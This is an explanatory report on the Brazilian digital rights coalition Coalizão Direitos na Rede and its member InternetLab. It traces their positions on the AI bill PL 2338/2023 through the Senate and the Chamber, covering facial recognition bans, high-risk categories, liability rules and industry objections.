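# InternetLab and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede: joint positions on Brazil's AI, platform and data laws

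## What the coalition is, who belongs to it and where InternetLab stands

InternetLab is a non-profit research centre on law and technology in São Paulo. Dennys Antonialli, Francisco Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente, researchers with ties to the University of São Paulo, founded it in 2014. They explain in InternetLab's *ANUARIO ILAB 2016 e 2017* (2017) that university bureaucracy had left them too little room for advocacy, and they treat research as their way of influencing policy. The centre studies how technologies affect people's rights in Brazil and takes the findings to legislators, judges and companies. By October 2017 its staff had taken part in more than ten public hearings in Congress.

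InternetLab belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a network of Brazilian civil society and academic organisations that takes common positions on internet law. The coalition's subjects include broadband access, personal data, online platforms and facial recognition. Since 2023 they have also included PL 2338/2023, the bill (*projeto de lei*, PL) for a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence.

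### Founding

The Coalizão Direitos na Rede grew out of the campaign for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights and the liability of online services. Its organisers had worked together in a movement named Marco Civil Já! ("Marco Civil now!"), according to a mid-2023 coalition manual. Two years after the law passed, they saw Congress, the government and the telecom operators weakening it. On 13 July 2016, at the Internet Forum in Porto Alegre, they launched the coalition and a campaign called "Internet under attack". *Relatório Completo Plenária Final* (Santos and Matheus, 2016) records that Renata Mielli, of the Barão de Itararé centre for alternative media, read the open letter to the closing plenary. It also reprints the founding declaration with its 17 signatories.

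Most of the threats in the declaration are specific acts and bills. The first is a ministerial order requiring the telecom regulator to revise the sector's rules, in terms that weakened operators' duty to serve everyone. The second is zero-rating, the practice of letting customers use chosen apps without using up their data. If a customer has a small allowance and is cut off when it runs out, those apps keep working but the rest of the internet doesn't. The signatories said this broke net neutrality, the rule that carriers treat all traffic alike.

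Several items in the declaration concern surveillance and speech. A parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime had produced bills that the signatories thought dangerous to privacy and free expression, and a Chamber committee had just approved giving police and prosecutors access to subscriber data without a court order. Lower-court judges had been blocking whole sites and apps. A June 2016 decree let federal agencies share databases without privacy safeguards. Brazil had no general data protection law, so the declaration asked Congress to pass one. The coalition later campaigned for the LGPD, the data protection law passed in 2018.

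The declaration defends the safeguards that the Marco Civil gave to intermediaries, meaning services that carry other people's content. It does not mention artificial intelligence or call for platform regulation. Seven years later, the matching principle in the 2023 manual no longer mentions the intermediary safeguards. It refers instead to free expression "above all" for historically marginalised groups, and the manual also reports a campaign for platform regulation.

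### Membership

InternetLab did not sign the Coalizão Direitos na Rede's 2016 declaration, although the English version on the coalition's website, *Rights in Network Coalition’s Declaration*, lists it among 44 names under the date of July 2016. The names must come from a later list of members, because they include Data Privacy Brasil, which opened only in 2018.

The dated documents give firmer evidence. In a letter of February 2023, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) sent proposals on surveillance to the justice minister, Flávio Dino. Another letter presented the coalition's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a set of briefing papers on the AI bill, to the Chamber of Deputies.

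| Document | Names listed | InternetLab | ITS Rio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding declaration, July 2016 | 17 | no | yes |
| Letter to the justice minister, February 2023 | 55 | yes | yes |
| Manual, mid-2023 | 55 | yes | yes |
| Letter to the Chamber, 7 August 2025 | 53 | yes | no |

The coalition's own membership totals are approximate. The letter of February 2023 gives a total of 52 organisations but lists 55, and the manual gives 56. InternetLab joined between July 2016 and February 2023; the lists do not narrow the date further.

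ITS Rio (Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade) is a Rio de Janeiro think tank that draws its researchers from several universities, according to Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* profile. It was a founder of the coalition and was still a member in mid-2023, just after the AI bill reached the Senate. By August 2025, ITS Rio and Instituto Educadigital were no longer on the member list, which was otherwise unchanged. The coalition gives no reason in its letter. ITS Rio's publications since then are therefore not evidence of the coalition's views.

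### How the coalition works

The coalition and the consumer institute Idec, a member from the start, both describe the network as horizontal and collaborative. Thematic working groups prepare the content, and an executive secretary signs letters on the coalition's behalf. Fabricio Solagna signed in that role in February 2023, and Janaina Spode did in August 2025.

The 2023 letter to the justice minister shows part of that process. It presents the work of the privacy and surveillance group, whose proposals included new limits on the intelligence services, an end to the purchase of surveillance tools, and a data protection law for criminal investigations. According to the letter, these proposals are based on the knowledge of the organisations in the group. The footnotes support this, citing studies by three members, IP.rec, IRIS and Data Privacy Brasil, as well as press reports and a campaign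 letter, but nothing by InternetLab. InternetLab may still have contributed in meetings or drafts, but the footnotes don't show that it did.

The AI group works in a similar way. In August 2025 its two "focal points", or contacts, were Paula Guedes and Fernanda Rodrigues. Rodrigues listed an address at IRIS. The e-mail link for Guedes leads to Data Privacy Brasil, but the letter also calls Guedes a consultant. It is unclear whether that member organisation or the coalition was paying for the work. The group offered to meet deputies and their staff in Brasília from 18 to 21 August.

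The founding declaration, the manual and the two letters contain no rule for how the coalition approves a text on behalf of more than fifty organisations. They don't mention a vote, a period for objections, or a way for a member to stand aside. The manual describes at length how a different body, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, elects its members and builds consensus, but it contains little about the coalition's own decisions beyond the words "horizontal" and "collaborative".

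InternetLab's name at the foot of a letter from the Coalizão Direitos na Rede shows that it belonged to the coalition on that date. It doesn't show that InternetLab wrote any of the letter or that its staff agreed with every line. The coalition also opens some statements to signatures from outside, as it did with a petition on AI regulation in April 2023 and a protest against Meta's content moderation changes in January 2025. Signing one of these is a deliberate act, so a signature is better evidence of agreement, though still not of authorship.

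### A seat at CGI.br

The coalition can also exert influence through the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which has overseen internet governance in Brazil since 1995. CGI.br sets the guidelines for registering .br domain names, and an associated non-profit, NIC.br, uses the income from registrations to carry out the committee's decisions. CGI.br cannot pass laws, but its recommendations can influence them. Its 2009 principles for the internet, which included net neutrality, became a starting point for the Marco Civil.

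CGI.br has 21 seats. According to the coalition's manual, ten go to government, four to business, four to civil society and three to the scientific community. Until 2003 the federal government chose all the members. Since then each non-government sector has elected its own for three-year terms. In the civil society election, every registered organisation votes for one candidate. The top four candidates take the seats and the next four become alternates.

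The Coalizão Direitos na Rede runs candidates in CGI.br elections. In 2023 it campaigned on a joint programme with dozens of partners, and it wrote the manual to persuade other organisations to register and vote. During the 2020–2023 term, councillors backed by the coalition coordinated CGI.br's working group on PL 2630/2020, the main bill on platform regulation in those years. However, councillors represent their sector, so a CGI.br resolution is not a coalition position.

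### InternetLab's closest peers

A few members appear repeatedly in the work on AI and data. One of them, Data Privacy Brasil, began in 2018 as a training school and added a research association in 2020; the two merged in 2026. It has taught more than 6,000 professionals and has run courses for the national data protection authority, which makes it more familiar with the regulator than most advocacy groups can be.

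Idec looks at technology from the perspective of consumer law. It worked on consumer rights long before the coalition existed.

IRIS, the Institute for Research on Internet and Society in Belo Horizonte, does legal research. IRIS (2016) reported taking part in the coalition's gathering in Porto Alegre, although it is not among the 17 signatories. At the same forum it also took a detailed position of its own, arguing that hotels and universities offering Wi-Fi should fall outside the net neutrality rules.

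IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, has studied the trade in hacking and surveillance tools. The coalition relied on that research when it told the justice minister that Brazilian authorities had hundreds of contracts for such equipment. LAPIN, the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet, does policy research in Brasília, where Congress sits. Another member with a similar name, LAPCOM, is the University of Brasília's laboratory on communication policy.

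Alongside these, InternetLab contributes empirical legal research and a habit of talking to all sides, including companies. In November 2016, for example, it brought Facebook and leaders of social movements together to discuss the platform's rules on speech and violence. It named AI, privacy and discrimination as a priority for 2018 and 2019, well before Congress had a general AI bill.

### Other networks and money

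The coalition is one of eleven networks that InternetLab lists on its website. Others include AlSur (a group of Latin American digital rights organisations), a Unesco network on AI ethics, and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. ITS Rio also belongs to the Global Network Initiative, which announced this in *ITS Rio joins GNI*.

InternetLab sorts its funders into three lists. The first names the institutional funders for 2025, which support the organisation as a whole: the Ford Foundation and Luminate. The Ford Foundation's *Internetlab Law and Technology Research Association* grant record lists $800,000 in support from November 2024 to October 2028. The second list, of those who funded particular projects in 2025, includes WhatsApp, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation, Privacy International and a Brazilian law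 firm. The third, of former funders, includes Google, Meta and TikTok. Since Meta owns WhatsApp, the Meta group was still funding InternetLab in 2025.

These companies have a direct stake in the coalition's positions on what platforms must do and when they must pay for harm. InternetLab says in its yearbook that any funding must leave it independent in designing and carrying out projects and free to publish any analysis or institutional position. IRIS, whose funders include TikTok Brazil and the legal information company Jusbrasil, similarly says on its *Funders* page that no funder has a right of approval over its results.

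These are the organisations' own commitments. InternetLab names its funders but not the amounts they give, so readers can't tell how much it would lose if WhatsApp withdrew. A company's appearance among project funders is not evidence that it shaped a coalition text. A better test of influence is to compare what InternetLab and the coalition asked of Congress with what the companies wanted.

### How a bill becomes law

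Brazil's Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies, and an ordinary bill must pass both. The AI bill began in the Senate, so the Chamber reviews it. If the Chamber approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto. If the Chamber rejects the bill, it does not become law. If the Chamber amends it, the changes go back to the Senate for a final decision.

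In each chamber, much depends on the rapporteur, the legislator who studies the bill for a committee or the full house and recommends how to vote. A rapporteur can propose individual amendments or a substitute text, which rewrites the whole bill. An advocacy group benefits greatly when the rapporteur adopts its wording, because colleagues then vote on the rapporteur's version and anyone who dislikes it has to find a majority to change it.

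When the bill returns to the Senate, senators can accept the Chamber's changes or restore their own wording, but they can't add new provisions. The coalition would then need a new bill to get anything that is in neither version.

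## The AI bill in the Senate, 2022 to 2024

On 29 September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies approved PL 21/2020, a general bill on artificial intelligence that consisted mainly of principles. Deputies had handled it under an urgency procedure with little public participation. The bill then went to the Senate, where its critics wanted a stricter bill.

Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) list the main objections to PL 21/2020 in a later technical note for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The bill did not ban any dangerous uses of AI, require any assessment of a system's effects on people or set up any means of enforcement. It also made compensation depend on fault, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan by a credit model would have had to prove that the bank or the developer had been careless, although even developers often can't explain how such a system reached its result.

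### The commission of jurists

In February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. Two members came from organisations in the coalition: Mariana Valente, a founder of InternetLab, and Bruno Bioni, the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil. They served as individual experts, so their membership doesn't make the draft a coalition text.

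The commission held public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists, and published its draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. The bill gave rights to everyone affected by an AI system and imposed duties that increased with the system's risk. It banned uses of excessive risk and allowed high-risk uses under conditions such as an impact assessment.

On 14 June 2023 the coalition published a letter supporting the bill. Azevedo and colleagues cite the letter when arguing that the bill continued the earlier debate rather than competing with the older proposals. They fault the commission for its lack of regional and racial diversity but call the bill an undeniable advance. From then on the coalition defended the bill while trying to tighten it.

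### The technical note of August 2023

Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo, Gabriela Buarque and José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, on the staff of coalition member LAPIN, wrote the coalition's most detailed text on the Senate bill. Me Representa, another civil society organisation, reviewed it, and the coalition issued it. For many articles, the text sets the bill's wording beside the proposed wording, so that a senator could easily turn a suggestion into an amendment.

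The footnotes cite research by other members. They cite IP.rec's 2022 submission to the commission of jurists alongside the request that the law presume individuals are vulnerable in dealings with AI. They also cite *Algo_Ritmos*, an InternetLab project on music platforms, as an example of using bots to look for gender bias in the artists that an algorithm recommends. This example supports the claim that outsiders can test a system without knowing exactly how it reaches its results.

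The paper called for a ban on four kinds of AI use. One was police use of facial and other biometric recognition for mass surveillance, together with predictive policing, which uses past crime data to forecast future crime. The others were lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, and systems that manipulate people through their vulnerabilities, among which the paper included emotion recognition. The bill already banned social scoring by public bodies and some kinds of manipulation. It classed crime prediction as high risk, which according to the paper amounted to permitting it.

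They also wanted every public body to publish ten items about each AI system it developed or used, on its website and without waiting for a request:

1. how the system works and what kinds of data it processes
2. its potential risks
3. who supplied it
4. which public body uses it
5. how the body acquired it, and at what price
6. who has or may get access to the personal data
7. the impact assessment, if the system is high risk
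8. the energy it has used since the start of its life cycle
9. how people can contest its use or ask for human review
10. anything else that other laws require, such as the LGPD or the freedom of information law

Public and private developers would have had to report the energy and water their systems consume, including in training and in data centres. The paper gave the example of a Google data centre in Uruguay that would use up to 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, as much as the daily drinking water of 55,000 people. It argued that there was too little data to show the full environmental impact of AI.

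The bill left the government to choose a competent authority. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the law itself to guarantee that authority's independence, with its own budget and secure terms for its directors. They also wanted it to be able to audit systems despite trade secrets, and to accredit universities and civil society groups to take part. They were willing to accept the existing data protection authority, the ANPD, in this role if it got more powers, money and staff. The Senate eventually chose the ANPD to supervise a new national system of AI regulation, the newspaper Brasil de Fato reported after the vote.

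The paper criticised the bill's liability rules but proposed no new wording. Under article 27, the supplier or operator of a high-risk system would pay for damage regardless of fault, in proportion to its part in causing the damage. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company would have to disprove it. The paper considered this better than PL 21/2020 but objected that fault was still the general rule. It also criticised the wording on proportion, because a victim may have no means of finding out whether the developer's training data or the operator's settings caused the harm.

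### The industry's case for waiting

The Senate created its AI committee on 15 August 2023, according to a later report by its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. He took charge of the text on 23 August. On 7 November, a business-led alliance, the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, sent the committee an open letter urging it not to rush. The signatories included the software association ABES, the AI association Abria and the São Paulo commerce federation. Demi Getschko, the head of NIC.br, also signed, as a university professor.

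The alliance argued that the jurists had done most of their work before generative AI reached the public in November 2022 and had drawn on a European proposal still under negotiation. It wanted senators to wait for the G7's work on AI principles and for new international technical standards. In the meantime, it said, Brazil could follow countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom, which relied on principles and voluntary agreements.

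The alliance also preferred regulation by sector. It cited civil aviation, where the regulator had issued 4,098 rules between 2006 and 2023 and surely knew more about aircraft than a central AI agency would. It warned that the bill's liability rules and penalties would be among the strictest in the world and would drive research away. It asked the Senate to consider starting from PL 21/2020 and to carry out a regulatory impact analysis.

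The digital rights groups disagreed with industry about urgency because they believed AI was already causing harm. Azevedo and colleagues had already pointed to wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and to discrimination in lending, and they regarded PL 21/2020 as the problem that the new bill was meant to fix. The two sides were closer on the role of sector regulators. In May 2024 the coalition proposed letting regulators settle technical details and even make exceptions to the list of high-risk uses, but it wanted Congress to write the list. Aviation is a favourable example for the industry's side, since few other fields have a regulator with thousands of rules.

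The argument for waiting for Europe no longer applied once the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, months before the Senate voted. The argument about liability remained because it did not depend on timing.

### Facial recognition, draft by draft

A live facial recognition system compares the face of each person passing a camera with a list of wanted people, and alerts officers to likely matches. Article 15 of the original bill let police use such systems continuously in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it for an individual prosecution. The permitted purposes were prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, and responding to crimes in progress.

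Azevedo and colleagues argued that Article 15 contradicted itself on crimes in progress. If a camera picks out a man in the middle of a robbery, the Constitution lets police arrest him without a warrant, and the Code of Criminal Procedure lets any bystander do the same. Yet Article 15 required a judge's permission in advance, which nobody can get for a robbery that has just begun. They concluded that the provision would be unconstitutional from the outset.

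The practical half of this argument is stronger. The constitutional exception covers the arrest, so a law could allow arrests without permission while still requiring permission to scan a crowd. But the argument is correct that the article, as drafted, offered police a power they could hardly use lawfully.

They proposed banning biometric identification in public security altogether, whether live or on recorded images. They cited a police trial in Wales in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. That figure comes from a 2018 article and describes older systems. They also objected that even a perfectly accurate system scans everyone, and that people who feel watched may stay away from a protest.

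Gomes presented a preliminary substitute text on 24 April 2024. Its article 14 reversed the form of the rule, banning real-time biometric identification in public places and then listing four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and trials, with a judge's prior authorisation, where there was reasonable evidence against a suspect and no other way to get the proof
- searches for victims and missing people, and grave, imminent threats to life or safety
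- crimes in the act with a maximum sentence above two years
- recapturing escaped defendants and carrying out arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions

The new text dropped the requirement for a specific federal law. It also resolved the contradiction over crimes in progress, but in the way the coalition least wanted, because police no longer needed a judge's permission to scan for them.

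The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) responded on 9 May in a joint submission with five partners. One was #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"), a national campaign to ban facial recognition in public security. The others were two criminal justice organisations, a research group at the federal public defenders' school and a group called Complexos. The coalition and its partners proposed ending article 14 after the word "prohibited" and striking all four exceptions.

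Their main reason was that none of the exceptions limits who is scanned. To find one escaped defendant at a station, a system has to examine every passenger's face. The signatories also described mistakes in Brazil, including one in which police escorted a football fan out of a full stadium in Sergipe. The state then abandoned its system. According to research they cited, the money spent on facial recognition in Bahia could have bought 1,500 ambulances.

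In June 2024 Senator Alessandro Vieira filed a milder amendment, on using caution and discretion when approaching a person whom a system has recognised, and the committee accepted it in part. Such a rule covers how officers treat someone after an alert but does not restrict the scanning itself.

The text that the Senate passed in December did not meet the coalition's most prominent demand. It places facial recognition under excessive risk, in article 13, item VII, but again attaches exceptions. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* describes these exceptions as covering all current uses in public security and criminal prosecution in Brazil. If that reading is right, police could keep using facial recognition as before, despite the nominal ban.

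### Weapons, the high-risk list and a borrowed phrase

The coalition did better on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The April text banned them only if they lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable effects or broke humanitarian law. In the joint submission, the signatories asked for an outright ban, with any detailed rules left to a separate law after a proper public debate. They also noted that the April text excluded national defence from the law's scope, which made it odd to include rules on military weapons. Brasil de Fato lists autonomous weapons among the systems banned in the version that passed.

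The original bill named 14 high-risk uses of AI. In April, Gomes replaced them with general criteria for regulators to apply later, though the list returned to the bill after that. In response to the April text, the coalition and its partners wanted ten of the 14 uses restored, with biometrics and predictive policing moved to the banned category. In health care, they argued, the text mentioned systems only where they threatened someone's physical integrity, yet software that only ranks patients can do serious harm. They cited an automated formula in the United States that calculated kidney function differently for Black patients and kept them low on transplant lists for years.

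The Senate's final text again lists high-risk fields, among them health, education, autonomous vehicles, and water and electricity supply. André Fernandes, director of IP.rec and a member of the coalition, still thought too much had been removed. Shortly before the committee vote, he told Brasil de Fato that many uses were no longer classified as high-risk and that many binding rules had become "good practices".

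One change follows the coalition's wording closely. The April text banned only the "implementation and use" of excessive-risk systems, and the joint submission asked to add their development and distribution. A month later Vieira filed amendment 8, titled "ban on development, distribution and application", and the committee accepted it in full. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill, doesn't show where Vieira got the idea, but the match in wording and timing makes the coalition a likely source.

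### What single organisations asked for

Idec sent Gomes its own submission on 8 May 2024, the day before the joint one (Idec, 2024). Like the coalition, it called for striking the exceptions in article 14 and banning autonomous weapons. But its proposed ban on facial recognition was narrower than the one in the technical note, because it kept the words "in real time" and so would not have covered searches of recorded footage.

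Idec went further on liability than the technical note. It drafted a replacement article that made suppliers and operators of every AI system jointly liable, regardless of fault. Joint liability means that a victim can claim the full sum from any company in the chain, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Consumers already have this protection under Brazil's consumer code, and Idec wanted to extend it to everyone. It argued that reversing the burden of proof was not enough when only the developer understands the system. It also called the fault-based rule plainly unconstitutional for public bodies, which the Constitution already holds liable without fault.

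Idec was also especially concerned about credit scoring and asked for it to be explicitly listed among the high-risk systems. It cited research on the credit bureau Serasa Experian, whose scoring used the first three digits of a person's postcode. Those digits had an 83% correlation with where non-white people lived, so a model can discriminate by race without receiving information about race. Overall, Idec judged that the April text added useful provisions on workers and copyright but reduced consumer protection.

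ITS Rio, a coalition member until at least mid-2023, finished a separate submission on the same day as Idec. In its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), the institute said it covered only a few points, chosen for their simplicity or large impact, because the deadline was short. It called for broad participation by citizens and business in deciding what kind of AI regulation suited Brazil. The coalition also wanted more participation, but it had already decided what kind of regulation it wanted.

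Several organisations had their own speakers at the committee's hearings. Bioni appeared for Data Privacy Brasil on 17 October 2023, in a session on the jurists' report. IP.rec, LAPIN and IRIS had speakers later that month, and ITS Rio spoke in October 2023 and again in September 2024. Paula Guedes represented the coalition on 2 July 2024. None of the seven speakers at the previous day's session on risk categories came from a digital rights group. Senado Federal lists no speaker for InternetLab at any of these hearings, so its only traceable involvement in the Senate phase is Valente's seat on the commission and the music research in the technical note.

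Members also differed on substance. According to the newspaper, Fernandes accepted facial recognition if a judge authorised it and the law provided for it. That position is close to article 15 of the original bill, which the coalition had rejected.

### The campaign and the vote

The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, postponed a vote planned for July 2024. Coalizão Direitos na Rede responded with a campaign under the hashtag #IAQueQueremos ("the AI we want"). Its leaflet from late 2024, *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos*, urged Congress to advance the 4 July version of the bill. It praised that version's rights to information, explanation and human review, and its rules on mass job losses and on payment for artists whose work trains AI.

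The leaflet still called for a ban on facial recognition in policing and criminal justice, but as part of a general appeal to pass the bill. It also tried to give politicians a personal interest in the bill by listing "all political parties" among those AI had already affected. The listing referred to Google's search, which had produced AI-written biographies of election candidates after the company said it would not.

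Gomes presented a new version on 28 November. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), dated 3 December, supported it despite setbacks for workers, including on the constitutional promise of protection against automation. The organisation was more worried about industry attempts to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more development and testing from impact assessments, and drop a rule on recommendation algorithms designed to hold people's attention.

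*Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023*, an analysis on the website of the São Paulo engineers' union (SEESP), said instead that the same version improved the labour rights provisions. The two judgements may differ because they compare the November version with different earlier texts. The April text had added protections for workers that the original 2023 bill lacked, so the November version could be weaker than the drafts just before it and still stronger than the original.

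The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators recording their opposition. The approved text kept the copyright chapter. Guedes told Brasil de Fato that the text guaranteed a minimum of safety in the use of AI, and that the coalition's remaining demands would have to go to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

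## The AI bill in the Chamber of Deputies since 2025

In April 2025, a month after the AI bill arrived from the Senate, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 deputies to examine it. Luisa Canziani chairs the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur. The committee first met on 20 May. According to the company blog Brownpipe, it had a deadline of ten plenary sessions to deliver an opinion, but it had still not delivered its report in August 2026.

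The coalition had urged senators to pass the bill despite its gaps. In the Chamber, it had to defend the text they had approved and also reopen the points it had lost in the Senate.

### A course, briefing papers and meetings

The coalition held a training course on AI for deputies and their staff, then wrote to the special committee on 7 August 2025, enclosing the first two *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* ("knowledge pills on AI"), one on rights and one on risk (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2025). The letter also asked for meetings in Brasília between 18 and 21 August to discuss the bill's text and the Chamber's procedure. It does not name the people who taught the course, so there is no basis for crediting InternetLab or any other member with it.

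The coalition set the bill's wording beside its own, as it had in its 2023 technical note. The two papers cover articles 5 to 16 but not liability or copyright, which come later in the bill.

### Rights for people affected by AI

Coalizão Direitos na Rede calls the bill's list of rights non-negotiable. Under the Senate text, everyone affected by an AI system would have the right to know they are dealing with one, the right to privacy and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. Someone denied a welfare benefit by such a system, for example, could find out why and ask an official to review the decision.

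The coalition accepts this grading but wants more of the rights to apply to every system. It would add the rights to information about what a system can and can't do, to human review of its decisions, and to notice when a developer uses someone's data for training, with the option to refuse. It would also extend the high-risk rights to any system that has caused harm or demonstrably threatens to, because nobody can foresee all the damage a supposedly low-risk system may do. It wants the rule on plain, age-appropriate language to cover all systems that affect vulnerable groups, including systems designed for the general public.

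The option to refuse the use of one's data for AI training would be the biggest change. The coalition derives it from the LGPD and the consumer code, but the LGPD lets organisations process data without consent on several grounds, so a right to refuse in every case, including for research, would go further than existing law.

The coalition also objects to two qualifications in the Senate text. One, in Article 6, makes the high-risk rights subject to the "state of the art", meaning what current technology allows. A company might then argue that it owes no explanation because nobody can explain its model. The coalition answers that a system nobody can explain even minimally is not fit for use, an argument it takes from a note by its member Ação Educativa and the NGO association Abong. The coalition's own draft is inconsistent, though. It deletes the phrase from the general rule but keeps it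 in the right to human review and adds it to the new right to review for all systems.

Article 8 waives human supervision of a high-risk system if supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company adopts effective alternatives. The coalition would keep any such system off the market. This position is easy to defend when supervision is impossible, but when supervision is possible and would take disproportionate effort, it would also exclude systems whose alternative safeguards work.

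### Checking the risk

A company's duties under the bill depend on whether its system is high risk. Article 12 provides for a preliminary assessment to determine this, but the assessment is optional in the Senate text, under which a company "may" carry one out. A firm that skips it could sell hospital software without establishing that the stricter duties apply. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the assessment to be compulsory.

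In November 2025, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) supported the bill as a starting point in its *Nota Pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial*. It welcomed the data protection authority (ANPD) as coordinator and asked for lighter duties for small firms. In a technical note in March 2026, CGI.br argued that a risk-based law contradicts itself if it makes risk assessment optional. It said the assessment could be short, with the developer comparing a system with the lists of banned and high-risk uses.

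CGI.br's support carries some weight because government and business together hold most of its seats. But that support is not entirely independent of the coalition, which runs candidates for the civil society seats.

CGI.br is stricter than the coalition on small firms. It would let regulators simplify the assessment, while the coalition would also let them waive it for small companies and start-ups. But the coalition wants small developers of high-risk systems to meet the full duties, so that large groups can't leave risky work to small firms and then buy them. CGI.br's wording serves that aim better, because a small firm that never assesses its system may not realise it has those duties.

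The coalition says a compulsory assessment would not affect innovation at all, because the bill exempts research and testing before release. That claim is too strong, since every product would still need an assessment before going on sale. But a check as simple as the one CGI.br describes would cost most firms little.

### Banned uses

The coalition again asked for a ban on live facial recognition in public security without the Senate's exceptions. It added that the Senate text allows police to use the technology in some cases but doesn't place those uses in any risk category. They might therefore escape the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even though the bill otherwise bans the technology as too dangerous.

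CGI.br made the same objection and, like the coalition in 2024, argued that even narrow exceptions require scanning everyone who passes by. Its note cites O Panóptico, a monitoring project that belongs to the coalition. In December 2025, O Panóptico counted 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, potentially covering 87 million people. In Buenos Aires, a system for finding about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on some 10 million people. CGI.br also cites the coalition's 2023 technical note in arguing that mass surveillance collects more data than the LGPD's principles permit.

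But CGI.br would still allow exceptions to the ban. It proposed deleting the Senate's list of exceptions and letting regulators create new ones for public security, criminal prosecution and missing people, after public consultation and under a specific law. The original 2023 bill also required a specific law.

The Senate text prohibits anyone from using live biometric identification in public places, with listed exceptions. The coalition's replacement prohibits it only "for public security purposes", which, read literally, would allow a shop to identify passing customers by their faces. The replacement also covers only real-time identification, although the 2023 technical note had asked for a ban on searches of recorded images too.

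The coalition also disputes the words "with the purpose of" in the Senate text, which bans systems built for certain purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. It wants the phrase deleted because intent is hard to prove, and because a tool that generates such material would otherwise be lawful if its developer had built it for something else.

CGI.br's example of this problem is Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, which produced sexualised images of women and children without consent. In January 2026, Idec asked the government to suspend it. CGI.br would keep the reference to purpose but let regulators ban a system whose developer repeatedly fails to prevent prohibited uses, once an official investigation has confirmed the failures. The coalition's wording would allow a ban without repeated failures, but it covers any system that "makes possible" the production of abuse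 material, which could include almost any capable image generator. CGI.br's proposal is slower but easier to apply to general-purpose models.

CGI.br also asked for a ban on systems intended to create sexual images of anyone without their consent. It pointed out that more than 90% of sexual deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) target women, while the Senate's ban protects only children. The coalition's paper on risk does not propose this addition.

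The coalition wants emotion recognition banned rather than classified as high risk. It argues that facial features don't reliably reveal what someone feels, and that expressions vary between people and cultures. Its draft ban covers public and semi-open places but allows use in clinical treatment, with informed consent and direct human supervision.

### Uses that should count as high risk

The coalition wants credit scoring back on the high-risk list, as Idec had asked in the Senate. CGI.br agrees, but only for scores in which AI plays a decisive part. It draws partly on an Idec publication about the credit bureau Serasa, one of whose models sorted the population into groups with names such as "ageing on the periphery" and "undisciplined consumers". If credit scoring is not high risk, the bill gives no right to an explanation to someone the model has put in the wrong group.

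Recommendation systems are more controversial. The coalition wants to restore a provision on large-scale systems that choose content to keep people on a platform, when those systems threaten free expression or other rights. It insists that the provision would not regulate platforms, because it covers the AI system and not the platform as a whole. The distinction is small in practice, since a social network's recommendation system largely determines what its users see.

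CGI.br was more cautious. It proposed deleting Article 77, which leaves AI systems that affect free expression, such as those that moderate content, to a separate law. The aim was to let regulators decide later whether to classify such systems as high risk, in coordination with the Marco Civil and any platform law.

The Senate text contradicts itself on crime prediction. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate whether they will offend, but article 14 allows profile-based predictions as a high-risk use. The coalition and CGI.br both want to remove the permission in article 14. CGI.br would still allow AI to help assess the credibility of evidence, as a high-risk use.

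The coalition also proposed stricter rules for AI in two other areas:

- In the courts, the high-risk category would include systems for administrative work, which the Senate text leaves out. The coalition argues that even these can affect access to justice.
- Police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns would have to use anonymised data where possible and follow the LGPD's principles on purpose, necessity and discrimination.

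### Objections from industry

Industry had already won changes in the Senate. Data Privacy Brasil reports that in November 2024 Gomes responded to requests from the National Confederation of Industry by removing worker protections, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments.

Copyright has become the bill's most contentious subject in the Chamber, according to The Rio Times. The Senate text would require companies to pay rights holders for using protected works to train commercial AI systems. Critics warn that this would drive AI development abroad, and the newspaper calls the rule stricter than those of the European Union, Japan and the United States. The bill sets fines of up to R$50 million.

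The coalition replies that training on protected works generates significant economic value and that creators deserve a fair share of it. CGI.br also wants to keep the copyright section but accepts that more detailed rules could come later. Neither reply shows that developers would stay in Brazil, which depends on whether they could avoid payment by training their models elsewhere.

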